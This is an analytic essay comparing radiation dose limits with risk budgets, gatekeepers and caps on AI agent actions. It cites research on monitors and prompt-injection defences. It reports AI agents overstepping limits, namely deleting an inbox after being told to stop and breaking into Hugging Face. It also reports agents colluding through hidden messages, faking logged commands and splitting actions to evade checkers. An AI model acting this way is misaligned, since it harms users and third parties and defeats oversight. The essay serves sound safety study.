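Rehani wants stricter controls than an alert. In Imalogix's *The Missing Piece in Medical Imaging Safety* (2025), he compares current policy to a busy junction with only a blinking green light, because the ordering doctor has complete discretion however high the patient's dose. He would model the controls on how pharmacies handle drugs. Anyone can buy some drugs, others need a prescription, and a few, such as narcotics, need close records and supervision.

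Under his scheme, a yellow light at an organ dose of about 30 to 40 mGy would prompt the doctor to pause and reassess. Above an organ dose of 100 mGy, or an effective dose of 100 mSv, the patient's scans would be treated somewhat like scheduled drugs, with more careful oversight. He accepts that others may want different numbers. He also endorses an "advisory dose budget", as long as it never halts necessary care.

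More people would reach the thresholds than it might seem. In the study by Miglioretti and her colleagues, a typical head CT gave a child's brain 66 mGy. One scan would turn on the yellow light, and a second would put the child in the most closely supervised group, although the two together give an effective dose of only about 4 mSv. The evidence on brain tumours may justify closer attention to children's head scans, but the same two scans would trigger the same review for an 80-year-old, with far less reason.

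The comparison with narcotics is also loose. A pharmacist checks past prescriptions partly because repeated use can lead to addiction, which makes the next dose more dangerous. Under the linear model, past scans don't make the next one more dangerous. Rehani's scheme makes more sense as a way to choose which patients' scans to review closely, since nobody can review every series thoroughly. A high total is a fair sign that a patient has had many scans or unusually high-dose ones, and may be due for more.

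Oversight can do more harm than good if the reviewer has power to refuse. Suppose 10,000 scans come up for review, each with a cancer risk of 0.05%. Of these, 8,500 would each cut the patient's chance of dying by 1%, and the other 1,500 by only 0.01%. Refusing all 1,500 poor scans would prevent

1,500 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) = 0.6 deaths.

Each good scan that the reviewer wrongly refused would cause an expected 0.0095 deaths. The review would do more harm than good after 64 such mistakes, which is fewer than 1% of the good scans. If the good scans cut the chance of dying by only 0.1%, the reviewer could wrongly refuse almost 1,200 of them, about one in seven, before the review did more harm than good.

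Review suits planned follow-up scans, where the benefit of each is often small and a delay of a few days rarely matters, but it works badly in emergencies. Rehani's advisory version largely avoids this problem because the treating doctor keeps the final decision. It would become a cap if reviewers could refuse scans, or if they took so long to answer that doctors stopped asking.

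## Approving AI actions one at a time and how their risks add up

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It may send emails, run code or pay invoices, often thousands of times with nobody watching. One way to supervise it is to have a separate checker, called a gatekeeper, estimate the probability that each action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high, much as a radiologist approves each request before the scan. But an agent can take more actions in a day than a patient has scans in a lifetime, so even a tiny risk per action can add up to a large one.

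### How a gatekeeper decides

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI systems should come with numerical safety guarantees. The design has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the predictions against the specification. Ideally, the verifier would prove that the system never violates the specification. Failing that, it could put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

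Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how to apply such a limit to single actions. Their gatekeeper approves an action only if its estimated probability of harm is below a threshold, e. The true probability is unknown because several theories of how the world works may fit the data. They compare these theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which, so a majority vote could overrule that person. The gatekeeper therefore uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible. If that estimate is below e, the true risk very probably is too, provided that the theories considered include the correct one.

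They tested several gatekeepers in a simple game. An agent picks one of ten options each turn, for up to 25 turns, and tries to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. One gatekeeper knew the true probabilities. It prevented nearly all explosions when its risk threshold was low, but explosions were common when it approved actions with up to a 10% chance of causing one. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The most cautious gatekeepers blocked almost everything, so the agent earned little.

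Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set a threshold for each output the system releases and a separate limit for the whole deployment. They warn that releases that each meet the threshold could together exceed the overall limit, so developers would have to check separately, or assume, that the total stays within it. One solution they suggest is a risk budget that the system uses up as it runs, but they leave the details to future work.

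### Adding up the risks

Let pᵢ be the probability that action i causes harm. The chance that at least one of n actions causes harm is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as Boole's inequality:

P(at least one harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ ne.

The inequality holds even if the risks are related. As with the thirty CT scans, simple addition can only overstate the total.

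If the actions are independent and each has a risk of exactly e, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

The table shows both figures for e = 1 in 100,000.

| Number of actions | Upper limit, ne | Chance of at least one harm if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | No useful limit | 99.995% |

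An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 10,000 actions in a little over a day and a million in under four months.

If every action carries a risk e of exactly 1 in 100,000, the expected number of harms after a million actions is ten, whether or not the actions are independent. Dependence affects how the harms cluster. If they all come from one rare flaw in the gatekeeper, most deployments will have no harms and a few will have many.

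The threshold only sets the maximum risk for each action, and most approved actions may be much safer. If their average risk is 1 in 10 million, the total risk of 10,000 of them is only 0.1%. The operator can't calculate this total from the threshold and has to add up the gatekeeper's estimates.

Those estimates also have to be accurate enough for such a low threshold to be meaningful. The four checkers compared in *SafePred* (2026) correctly labelled between 79% and 91% of individual steps from recorded runs of computer-using agents. Most of what an agent does in ordinary use is harmless, so these error rates don't mean that 9% to 21% of approved actions would cause harm. But if 1 in 1,000 proposed actions would be harmful and the gatekeeper misses a tenth of those, about 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions will do harm, which is ten times the threshold in the table.

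Testing a gatekeeper to that standard would take a long time. To be 95% confident that the rate of harm is at most 1 in 100,000, a developer would need to see about 300,000 independent actions without any harm.

### Spending a fixed total

Instead of choosing a threshold and accepting whatever total results, an operator can choose the total first. Suppose she will accept a 1% chance of any harm over 10,000 actions. If she divides it equally, the threshold for each action is

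e = 0.01 / 10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

This is ten times stricter than the threshold in the table. By Boole's inequality, the total risk can't exceed 1%, as long as the gatekeeper's estimates are not too low.

An equal split wastes much of the allowance, because a very safe action uses only a little of its share. Engineers who plan routes for robots and vehicles face the same problem when they divide an allowed risk of failure among a route's steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats this as sharing out a scarce resource. In simulations for *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), an equal split produced a true risk far below the allowance, while an optimized split used nearly all of it.

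The gatekeeper can avoid this waste by charging each action its own estimated risk. It keeps a running total, S, and approves an action with risk r only if

S + r ≤ B,

where B is the whole budget. It then adds r to S.

Suppose an agent has a total risk budget of 1%. It has 9,990 routine actions to take, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million, and ten large payments to make, each with a risk of 1 in 2,000. The routine actions add up to a risk of about 0.1% and the payments to about 0.5%, so all of them fit within the budget. Splitting the budget equally across the 10,000 actions would block every payment, because it would limit each action to a risk of 1 in 1 million.

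| Rule | Routine action | Large payment | Most risk over 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1 in 100,000 | Approve | Block | 10% |
| 1% split equally | Approve | Block | 1% |
| 1% charged by estimated risk | Approve | Approve until the budget runs out | 1% |

The agent in this example has about 0.4% left, enough for eight more payments. The gatekeeper would have to block the ninth, however useful it was.

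An equal split also requires the operator to know in advance how many actions there will be. If she doesn't, she can use shares that keep shrinking. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one such schedule, in which action k gets

B / [k(k + 1)].

These shares never add up to more than B, however long the agent runs. With a 1% budget, the first action may carry a risk of 0.5%, the hundredth about 1 in a million, and the ten-thousandth 1 in 10 billion. After enough actions, the agent can therefore do almost nothing risky.

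Renewing the allowance avoids this. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) combines a fixed amount with a rate, so that the risk up to step T must stay below

ρ + δT,

where ρ is the fixed part and δ is the extra risk allowed at each step. If δ is zero, the total is fixed. If ρ is zero, the limit is purely a rate, and the total can grow for as long as the agent runs, much as a radiation worker's lifetime dose can grow under a yearly limit.

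Some recent gatekeepers also control a rate. *CORA* (2026), which covers agents that operate mobile phones, sets its threshold to control the expected harm per step. The guarantee in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) holds at every moment, but it covers the average error rate among released outputs, so with a target of 1%, 10,000 outputs could still include about 100 errors.

### Privacy budgets and safety costs

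Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The data holder adds random noise to each answer, and a number, ε, measures the privacy loss from that answer. In the basic version, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of exp(ε).

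The simplest composition rule is addition:

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

Ten answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to a total ε of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) describes a filter that stops answering questions when the total would exceed a set budget. It also proves that adding the ε values still works when people choose each question's ε after seeing the earlier answers.

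Simple addition often overstates the loss. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) discusses a tighter rule, under which the total grows more slowly in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01, addition gives 100, while the standard version of the tighter rule gives about 6.3 if the data holder accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss. The total is lower because the leaks partly cancel, since one noisy answer may suggest that a person is in the data and the next that she isn't. A harmless action doesn't cancel a harmful one, so the total in a budget for AI harm can't be lowered in the same way.

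The data holder can calculate the privacy loss, ε, before releasing an answer because she chooses the noise added to it. She doesn't need to predict what anyone will do with the answer.

Safe reinforcement learning has a different kind of budget. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In the constrained version it also incurs costs for unsafe behaviour, and its expected total cost must stay within a budget:

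E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ B.

The training software can add up these costs because the designer defines them. For example, she might assign a cost of one point each time a robot touches a wall. How meaningful the total is depends on which costs she chose.

A limit on the average can still allow rare disasters. A robot that incurs 100 penalty points in one run out of 100 and none in the others averages one point per run, the same as a robot that incurs one point every time. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It therefore calculates a threshold for each action from the remaining budget and time. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead rules out actions that would leave too little budget to finish safely.

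The gatekeeper of an AI agent on the open internet can't set the risk of an email the way a data holder sets privacy risk by choosing how much noise to add, and no designer has listed the risk of every action the agent might take. The gatekeeper therefore has to estimate each action's risk, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the budget.

### Tests of budgets for AI agents

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents at one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure to losses in a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, it was 48 times the limit. A shared budget, which deducted a cautious estimate of each order's unrecoverable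 loss, kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs.

The budget let through only 14% of the sudden burst of orders. Once the agents had spent it, ordinary purchases had to wait until it renewed. The budget also depended on accurate charges. When the charges were half the correct amount, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went through. Charges that were accurate on an ordinary day also failed in 59% of runs if the event that triggered the orders made the losses harder to recover.

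*Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single agent. Each action's toll is deducted from a reserve, and if the toll is more than what remains, the software may switch to a safer action or refer the decision upwards.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a shared budget on agents under attack. Their gatekeeper samples several possible outcomes of each action, gives the worst ones extra weight, and compares the result with the remaining budget. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, one type of attack succeeded 48% of the time against the full system and 81% without the shared budget. Removing any other component raised the success rate less.

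The experiment can't show that a shared budget works better than a separate threshold for each step, because removing the budget apparently also removed the rule for blocking actions. With another model, Llama3-70B, attacks succeeded exactly as often without the budget as with no defence at all (87.75%). The budget is also measured in points on a risk score, so it doesn't limit the probability of harm.

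Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They simulated a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and adopts only those that pass a statistical test. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds in each of four settings. When each test had its own 5% allowance for error, the system adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 3.35% to 3.95% of trials. When all the tests shared a total allowance of 5%, this fell to 0.15% to 0.20%.

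The shared allowance made the system slower to improve. In one setting, the system adopted an average of 5.03 useful changes per trial, compared with 5.36 under separate allowances, and needed about 20% more evidence. Almost all the mistakes the shared allowance prevented were changes that would have made no difference. Harmful changes were already very rare with separate allowances, so sharing the allowance could prevent little additional harm.

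Over a much longer run, a budget can block nearly everything. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a million proposed self-modifications, with a budget that allows one expected mistake in total if all of them are unsafe. Splitting that budget equally lets the gatekeeper accept an unsafe change only one time in a million. If its average scores for safe and unsafe changes are only one standard deviation apart, it can accept only about 87 of every million safe changes. A verifier that could prove half the safe changes safe, and never approved an unsafe one, would accept 500,000. It would use none of the budget, but it would need a proof for every change it approved.

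### Checking steps and checking whole sequences

A gatekeeper can use an agent's earlier actions as evidence about the next one, as a doctor uses a patient's earlier images. The earlier actions matter because a harmful aim can be spread over several steps that each look reasonable, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) explains. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a gatekeeper that scores an action's immediate danger separately from the risk built up over the sequence. The gatekeeper can allow the action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is uncertain or the danger comes from the sequence as a whole.

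Current checkers make many mistakes in judging both single steps and whole sequences. The one in *StepGuard* (2026) was right about 84.8% of single steps and 83.0% of whole sequences. A checker from *AgentDoG* (2026) was better than the model it was built on at judging whole sequences but worse at judging single steps, so being good at one task doesn't guarantee being good at the other. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a result in which leading models scored only 76.7% on whole sequences, using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms. Since the test sets differ, these scores don't settle whether steps or sequences are easier to judge.

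The checkers that *ATBench* (2026) tests also differ from a gatekeeper in timing, because they judge completed sequences. Their verdicts can help developers find out what went wrong, but they come too late to stop the harm. A gatekeeper has to decide after seeing only part of the sequence.

Researchers sometimes turn verdicts on steps into a verdict on the sequence. For some checkers, *AgentDoG* counts a sequence as unsafe if any step in it looks unsafe. False alarms then add up just as risks do. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, independently of one another, it will flag

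1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of harmless 20-step sequences. Judging the whole sequence at once avoids this, but the checker has to read a much longer record. One model in the *AgentDoG* tests could not fit some full sequences into the text it was able to process.

Even with an excellent judge of whole sequences, risks would add up across sequences. A million actions make 50,000 sequences of 20 steps. If each approved sequence had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm would be about 39%.

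## When case-by-case approval is better than a fixed budget for AI actions

If the gatekeeper is always right, a cap on an AI agent's actions could block only worthwhile ones, so the way the agent's risks add up doesn't justify a cap. But real gatekeepers make mistakes, and a cap limits some kinds of mistake more easily than others.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Let action i have a benefit bᵢ and an expected harm rᵢ, in the same unit, as in the model of a patient's scans. The gatekeeper doesn't know bᵢ exactly. It estimates the benefit as bᵢ + mᵢ, where mᵢ is its error, and approves the action when

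bᵢ + mᵢ > rᵢ.

If mᵢ is positive, the gatekeeper may approve an action that does more harm than good. Underestimating the harm has the same effect.

Suppose the operator stops the agent after N approved actions. She gives up

Σ (bᵢ − rᵢ), summed over the approved actions after the Nth.

The cap helps only if this sum is negative, which means that the blocked actions would have done more harm than good overall.

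A cap of 100 or 1,000 actions makes sense only if later actions are worse than earlier ones. If the agent's proposals and the gatekeeper's mistakes stay much the same over time, the actions after the cap would be worth as much on average as the ones before it. If that average is positive, the cap blocks useful work. If it is negative, the operator shouldn't run the agent at all.

The exception is when the total harm is worse than the sum of its parts. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, give the example of a log entry, planted by an attacker, that makes an agent restart a service over and over. The rules may permit every restart, but together they keep the service offline. If n restarts cause a total harm of hn + cn², where h and c are positive constants, the nth restart adds

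h + c(2n − 1).

If a gatekeeper treats every restart as the first, it will count only h + c each time, and a cap would prevent some of the harm. A gatekeeper that knew the running total could do better than a cap by refusing the first restart that wasn't worth its added harm, as a doctor could with doxorubicin.

### How a 20% overestimate reverses the answer

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its website. The agent proposes 100 repairs worth $15 each, followed by 900 cosmetic changes worth $9 each. Any repair or cosmetic change might break a page that customers need, and the expected harm from each is $10.

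An accurate gatekeeper approves the repairs and refuses the cosmetic changes, so the company gains 100 × $5 = $500. A cap of 100 changes would make no difference.

If the gatekeeper overestimates every benefit by 20%, it values a repair at $18 and a cosmetic change at $10.80. It therefore approves everything, and the result is

100 × $5 − 900 × $1 = −$400.

Now the cap of 100 turns a loss of $400 into a gain of $500, but only because the repairs came first.

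| Gatekeeper | Order of proposals | No cap | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Any | +$500 | +$500 |
| Overestimates by 20% | Repairs first | −$400 | +$500 |
| Overestimates by 20% | Random | −$400 | About −$40 |
| Overestimates by 20% | Cosmetic changes first | −$400 | −$100 |

If the changes come in random order, only about ten of the first 100 are repairs. The cap reduces the company's losses, but switching the agent off would eliminate them.

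The bias does so much damage because most proposals are close to breaking even. An overestimate of 10% would have been harmless, since the gatekeeper would have valued a cosmetic change at $9.90 and refused it. When the benefit is 20 times the risk, as with the eleventh scan, even a large bias would not change the decision.

If the operator knows the size of the gatekeeper's bias, she doesn't need a cap. She can tell the gatekeeper to approve a change only if its estimated benefit is above $12, which lets through the repairs and stops the cosmetic changes, whatever order they arrive in. A cap is more useful if she knows roughly how much worthwhile work there is but not how biased the gatekeeper is.

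Economists have studied the same problem in people. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, shows that a cap across many decisions can be the best rule when the decision-maker has a constant bias, because it forces them to trade one choice off against another. If the website's gatekeeper could see all 1,000 proposals before choosing 100, it would pick the repairs, because it still ranks them above the cosmetic changes. But it usually has to decide on each action before seeing the next.

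Halac and Yared (2014) study governments that are inclined to overspend. A firm fiscal rule restrains them, but no rule can cover every shock to the economy, so some discretion may be worth the overspending it allows.

### Reviewers who get worse over time

People who approve an agent's actions seem to get worse at catching dangerous ones as a session goes on, which is one of the conditions for a useful cap. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs programs on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

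A drop like that could make later approvals harmful. Suppose each safe action is worth $1, one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous action does $1,100 of damage. A reviewer who approves every safe action and catches 17% of the dangerous ones gains the user

$999 − 0.83 × $1,100 = $86

per 1,000 proposals. At 5%, the user loses $46. Stopping after about 50 requests would then be sensible.

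Replacing the reviewer looks more valuable than capping the actions a poor reviewer can approve. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. In the example, using it would gain the user $878 per 1,000 proposals. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had no files of their own at stake, so careful users may do much better than 13.6%. Still, the gap is wide enough to favor replacing the reviewer.

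### Consent and benefit

No published work seems to compare limits on AI actions with the exemption for patients. Applying the conditions for that exemption to AI is therefore an argument from analogy, and no expert consensus supports it.

The first condition is that the person at risk also benefits and consents. An agent can easily fail this condition by putting other people at risk, for example by emailing a company's customer list to a supplier. Consent is a problem even when the risk falls on the user, because a user who agrees to a task has not necessarily agreed to every step. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

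Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the automated checker let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

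Clearer instructions help, up to a point. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three AI models were at least 97% accurate in deciding whether to act or ask when a written rule settled the question, but they did worse when the limits of their authority were ambiguous. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that some ambiguity is unavoidable because no instruction covers everything, and that AI agents will need discretion, just as human agents do under the law.

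Another condition is that the benefits of actions vary widely, so a cap would block some very valuable ones. An agent that fixes a payroll system one minute and renames a file the next meets this condition. Promotional emails fit it less well, because if each is worth a few cents to the sender, the sender loses little when a cap blocks everything after the first thousand.

### Harms that combine and risks nobody can estimate

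The risks from CT scans add up without compounding, at least under the linear model, but some AI harms compound, as those from repeated restarts do. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives the example of one agent reading data from a sensitive source and another later writing related data into a different application. Each step may look reasonable and neither agent has to be malicious, but the first step makes the second more dangerous because together they move the data somewhere it isn't allowed to go.

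Case-by-case approval also needs some estimate of each action's risk. An operator can build up records of what happens when agents edit code or issue small refunds, but the risk of commitments to outsiders is harder to estimate. *Insuring Every Action* treats these commitments as impossible to price at any budget, because the agent's owner can't cancel them unilaterally, and refers them to a human.

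A budget measured in risk needs the same estimates. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes risk budgets for the components of an AI system, but someone still has to define harm and choose acceptable budgets for each field of use. A cap on the number of actions is easy to enforce because it needs no risk estimates, but it counts deleting a database the same as correcting a spelling mistake.

### Competence, ruin and disguise

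A good judge must be independent as well as competent. Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the checker got worse at spotting actions that went too far.

Two independent reviewers can still miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker missed 116 dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. Adding a human to the checker would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

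The medical exemption also relies on no single scan doing ruinous harm to anyone but the patient. A scan can at worst kill the person it was meant to help, while an agent that controls a hospital's computers could harm hundreds of people in one step. A cumulative budget is weak protection against such an action, because the agent might take it first, while the budget is still full, so it is better to prohibit the action. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, generally favours judgement over strict rules, but makes exceptions where errors would be severe, where judgement may be unreliable, and where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Claude Code has some prohibitions of this kind. For instance, the checker is designed never to approve sending secret data to an outside service.

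Finally, doctors have no reason to disguise one harmful scan as ten harmless ones, but an attacker who has taken control of an agent may well split a theft into small steps. Anthropic's checker treats a chain of joined commands as one action and examines programs the agent has written before the agent runs them. A risk budget adds little here, because if the gatekeeper rates each step's risk at almost zero, the running total will also be almost zero.

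### Three kinds of AI action

These conditions hold for some uses of the same agent and fail for others.

| Use of the agent | Medical counterpart | Who mainly benefits | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the user's own files | Patient | The user | Case-by-case approval without a cap |
| Acting on strangers' systems | Public exposure | The user | Approval, plus a cap on the total risk to each stranger |
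| Trial with consenting users | Research volunteer | The developer and later users | A limit on harm that an independent committee sets in advance |

**The user's own files.** Suppose an agent needs to make 5,000 edits to convert a program to a new programming language. A cap of 1,000 would leave the program partly converted, which may be worse than not starting. Claude Code lets an agent edit files within the user's project without consulting the checker, because programmers can normally review such edits and restore the old version. That rule is sound when the user, like a patient, both bears the risk and gets the benefit. It doesn't extend to permanent deletions or to files that contain other people's secrets.

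The equivalent of the public dose limit would cap the total risk that all agents impose on one stranger. Suppose 1,000 agents each send one request a second to a small shop's website. Each agent is acting reasonably, but together they may knock the site offline. The shop can see the total and the agents' operators can't, so the shop's own limit on incoming requests may be the most practical cap.

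Agents don't always accept such limits. Du and colleagues tested cases in which a web page didn't exist or a site refused requests because it had received too many. When a page was missing, agents without protection did something unsafe in 83% of runs, such as looking through pages the user hadn't asked for. None did so under *RATION*, which combines permissions for single actions with limits on totals.

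One action may need both case-by-case approval and a fixed budget, much as dose limits in an X-ray procedure cover the staff but not the patient. If an agent sends emails for a user, the user can accept risks to his own reputation case by case, while a cap limits how much unwanted mail each recipient gets.

Suppose 500 volunteers in a trial each let a new AI agent take 600 actions, to test whether fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its actions cause serious harm. If the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the 300,000 actions will cause an expected three harms, and each volunteer bears a risk of about 0.6%. The volunteers may gain something, but most of the value of the knowledge goes to others, as it does in research that exposes volunteers to radiation.

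A fixed limit works well here because stopping early also provides information. Suppose the organizers agree to stop at the first serious harm. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, they will probably stop after about 10,000 actions, with one harm instead of 30, and they will have learned that the agent isn't ready. An ordinary user whose agent stopped halfway through his work would gain much less.

### Whose total counts

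A budget for each agent may miss most of a harm that many agents cause together. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

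Separate budgets would have been easy to pool. Some agents looked for others that had little of their running allowance left, and so little to lose, and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group.

A budget for OpenAI's whole test would have been better, but only if it relied on an accurate record of what the agents did. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes METR saw were small tests. For Hugging Face, the relevant total would also include attacks by anyone else's agents.

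The break-in is better evidence for monitoring agents as a group than for action budgets. A competent gatekeeper should have refused the first attempt to upload a malicious file to another company's servers, because even one such upload was an unacceptable risk.

### How budgets go wrong

Harmless work can use up a budget. If each routine action carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, 100,000 of them will use up a total risk budget of 1%. An agent that acts every ten seconds would reach that limit in under 12 days.

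A budget that counts only suspicious actions can still run out during harmless work. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its checker blocks 20 actions in a session. In Anthropic's test, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions.

An exhausted budget may also stop an agent from preventing harm. Suppose an agent that runs a company's servers has used up its budget on upgrades when it discovers that a thief has an employee's password. Cancelling the password has a 0.1% risk of locking out customers, while leaving it active has a 20% risk of theft. A budget that counts only the risk of acting would block the cancellation.

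The gatekeeper could instead count the risk of acting minus the risk of waiting against the budget. Cancelling the password would then count as a negative amount, which fixes the problem in the example. But the agent shouldn't be able to use that credit for other actions, or it could increase its budget by creating small emergencies and solving them.

A cap on the number of actions also gives the agent a reason to take fewer, larger risks. Under a cap of 100, deleting a whole folder in one command uses fewer of the allowed actions than checking and deleting 50 files separately. A limit on the size of each action gives the agent a reason to split large actions into small ones. Under the scheme in *Insuring Every Action*, payments below a fixed amount carry no charge, so an agent could avoid the charge on a large refund by splitting it into small ones, unless the software adds related payments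 together.

### What budgets can prevent

The strongest argument for a budget is that one checker may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A hospital has several radiologists, and one radiologist's strange belief may not affect the others. Suppose an AI gatekeeper misclassifies a certain type of customer record as a spare copy. It rates the risk of losing something important at 1 in 10 million per deletion, when the true risk is 1 in 100. After 1,000 deletions, the company can expect ten losses, but the budget will have recorded a total risk of only 0.01%.

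A limit of 50 deletions would have kept the expected losses to half a record. The limit works because it doesn't depend on the estimates that were wrong. Budgets are therefore most useful against shared errors when they count something the gatekeeper doesn't have to judge, such as deletions or dollars.

Those errors do more damage when an agent works quickly. Du and colleagues point out that ordinary computer permissions rely on people acting slowly and fearing the consequences of misconduct, while an agent can act at machine speed without that fear. Suppose an agent handles 360 orders an hour and damages 1% of them. If the staff notice after eight hours, it will have damaged about 29 orders. With a limit of 50 orders an hour, it would have damaged about four. But the limit also stops about 86% of the agent's useful work, so it is hard to justify if the staff could easily repair the orders.

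A fixed limit makes more sense for actions that people can't undo, such as permanently deleting an inbox or publishing a secret. When an action is reversible, people can find a repeated mistake a week later and undo every instance, so the total harm need not be permanent. This is a good reason to limit only irreversible actions.

### Review thresholds

When a budget runs out, it can trigger a review instead of stopping the agent. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared consider a decision-maker who knows more than his supervisor but always wants to go too far. If checking his information takes little enough effort, the best rule lets him act freely below a threshold and ask for a check when he has good reason to exceed it. If checking takes too much effort, other rules may be better.

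A check on an AI agent may be easy to do and still have little value. When Claude Code hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, the decision goes to the kind of reviewer who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The user may pay more attention after 20 blocks than after 20 routine requests, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this. It does report that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, asking them to approve a whole plan seems to get them to think, and it lets them judge the series of actions before it starts.

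*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests that institutions approve rules rather than individual actions. An agent may act alone when an action clearly falls within the rules, must ask when the action is on the boundary, and must refer the action to a higher authority or abstain when the action is outside the rules. The more severe the possible harm, the more certain the agent must be that the action is authorized.

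People who set standing rules may avoid making them firm. Yan compared three ways for 113 people to supervise a simulated assistant, which sometimes went beyond its task. People who approved every action separately blocked 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 40% for people who set standing rules beforehand. Yan recruited some of the second group later, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", and 81% were set to "ask", which mostly postponed the decision. Participants then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The few firm rules blocked 31 of the 46 excessive actions they covered, but people who choose "never" are probably stricter to begin with.

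### Benchmarks for a whole task

*RATION* combines hard limits with a comparison to past runs of similar tasks. If the user says to send at most three emails, the software blocks the fourth. It also tracks the agent's total number of actions, how many of them change data or contact outsiders, and how much text the agent processes. When any of these totals passes the 95th percentile of the past runs, the software holds the next action and tells the agent to reconsider. The agent may propose the action again, and the threshold rises by half.

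Du and colleagues tested the parts separately on tasks in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. Without any defence, 53.7% of attacks succeeded on one set of tasks. Limits on single actions reduced this to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. Both kinds of limit came from the user's request. A list of permitted tools brought the rate down to 5.9%, and the benchmarks brought it down to 1.4%.

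Adding the benchmarks reduced the share of attacked tasks that the agent still completed from 63.6% to 57.3%, though the margins of error are wide. On another set of tasks, the benchmarks stopped no additional attacks. The evidence is therefore better for the firm totals that came from the user's own request than for the statistical ones.

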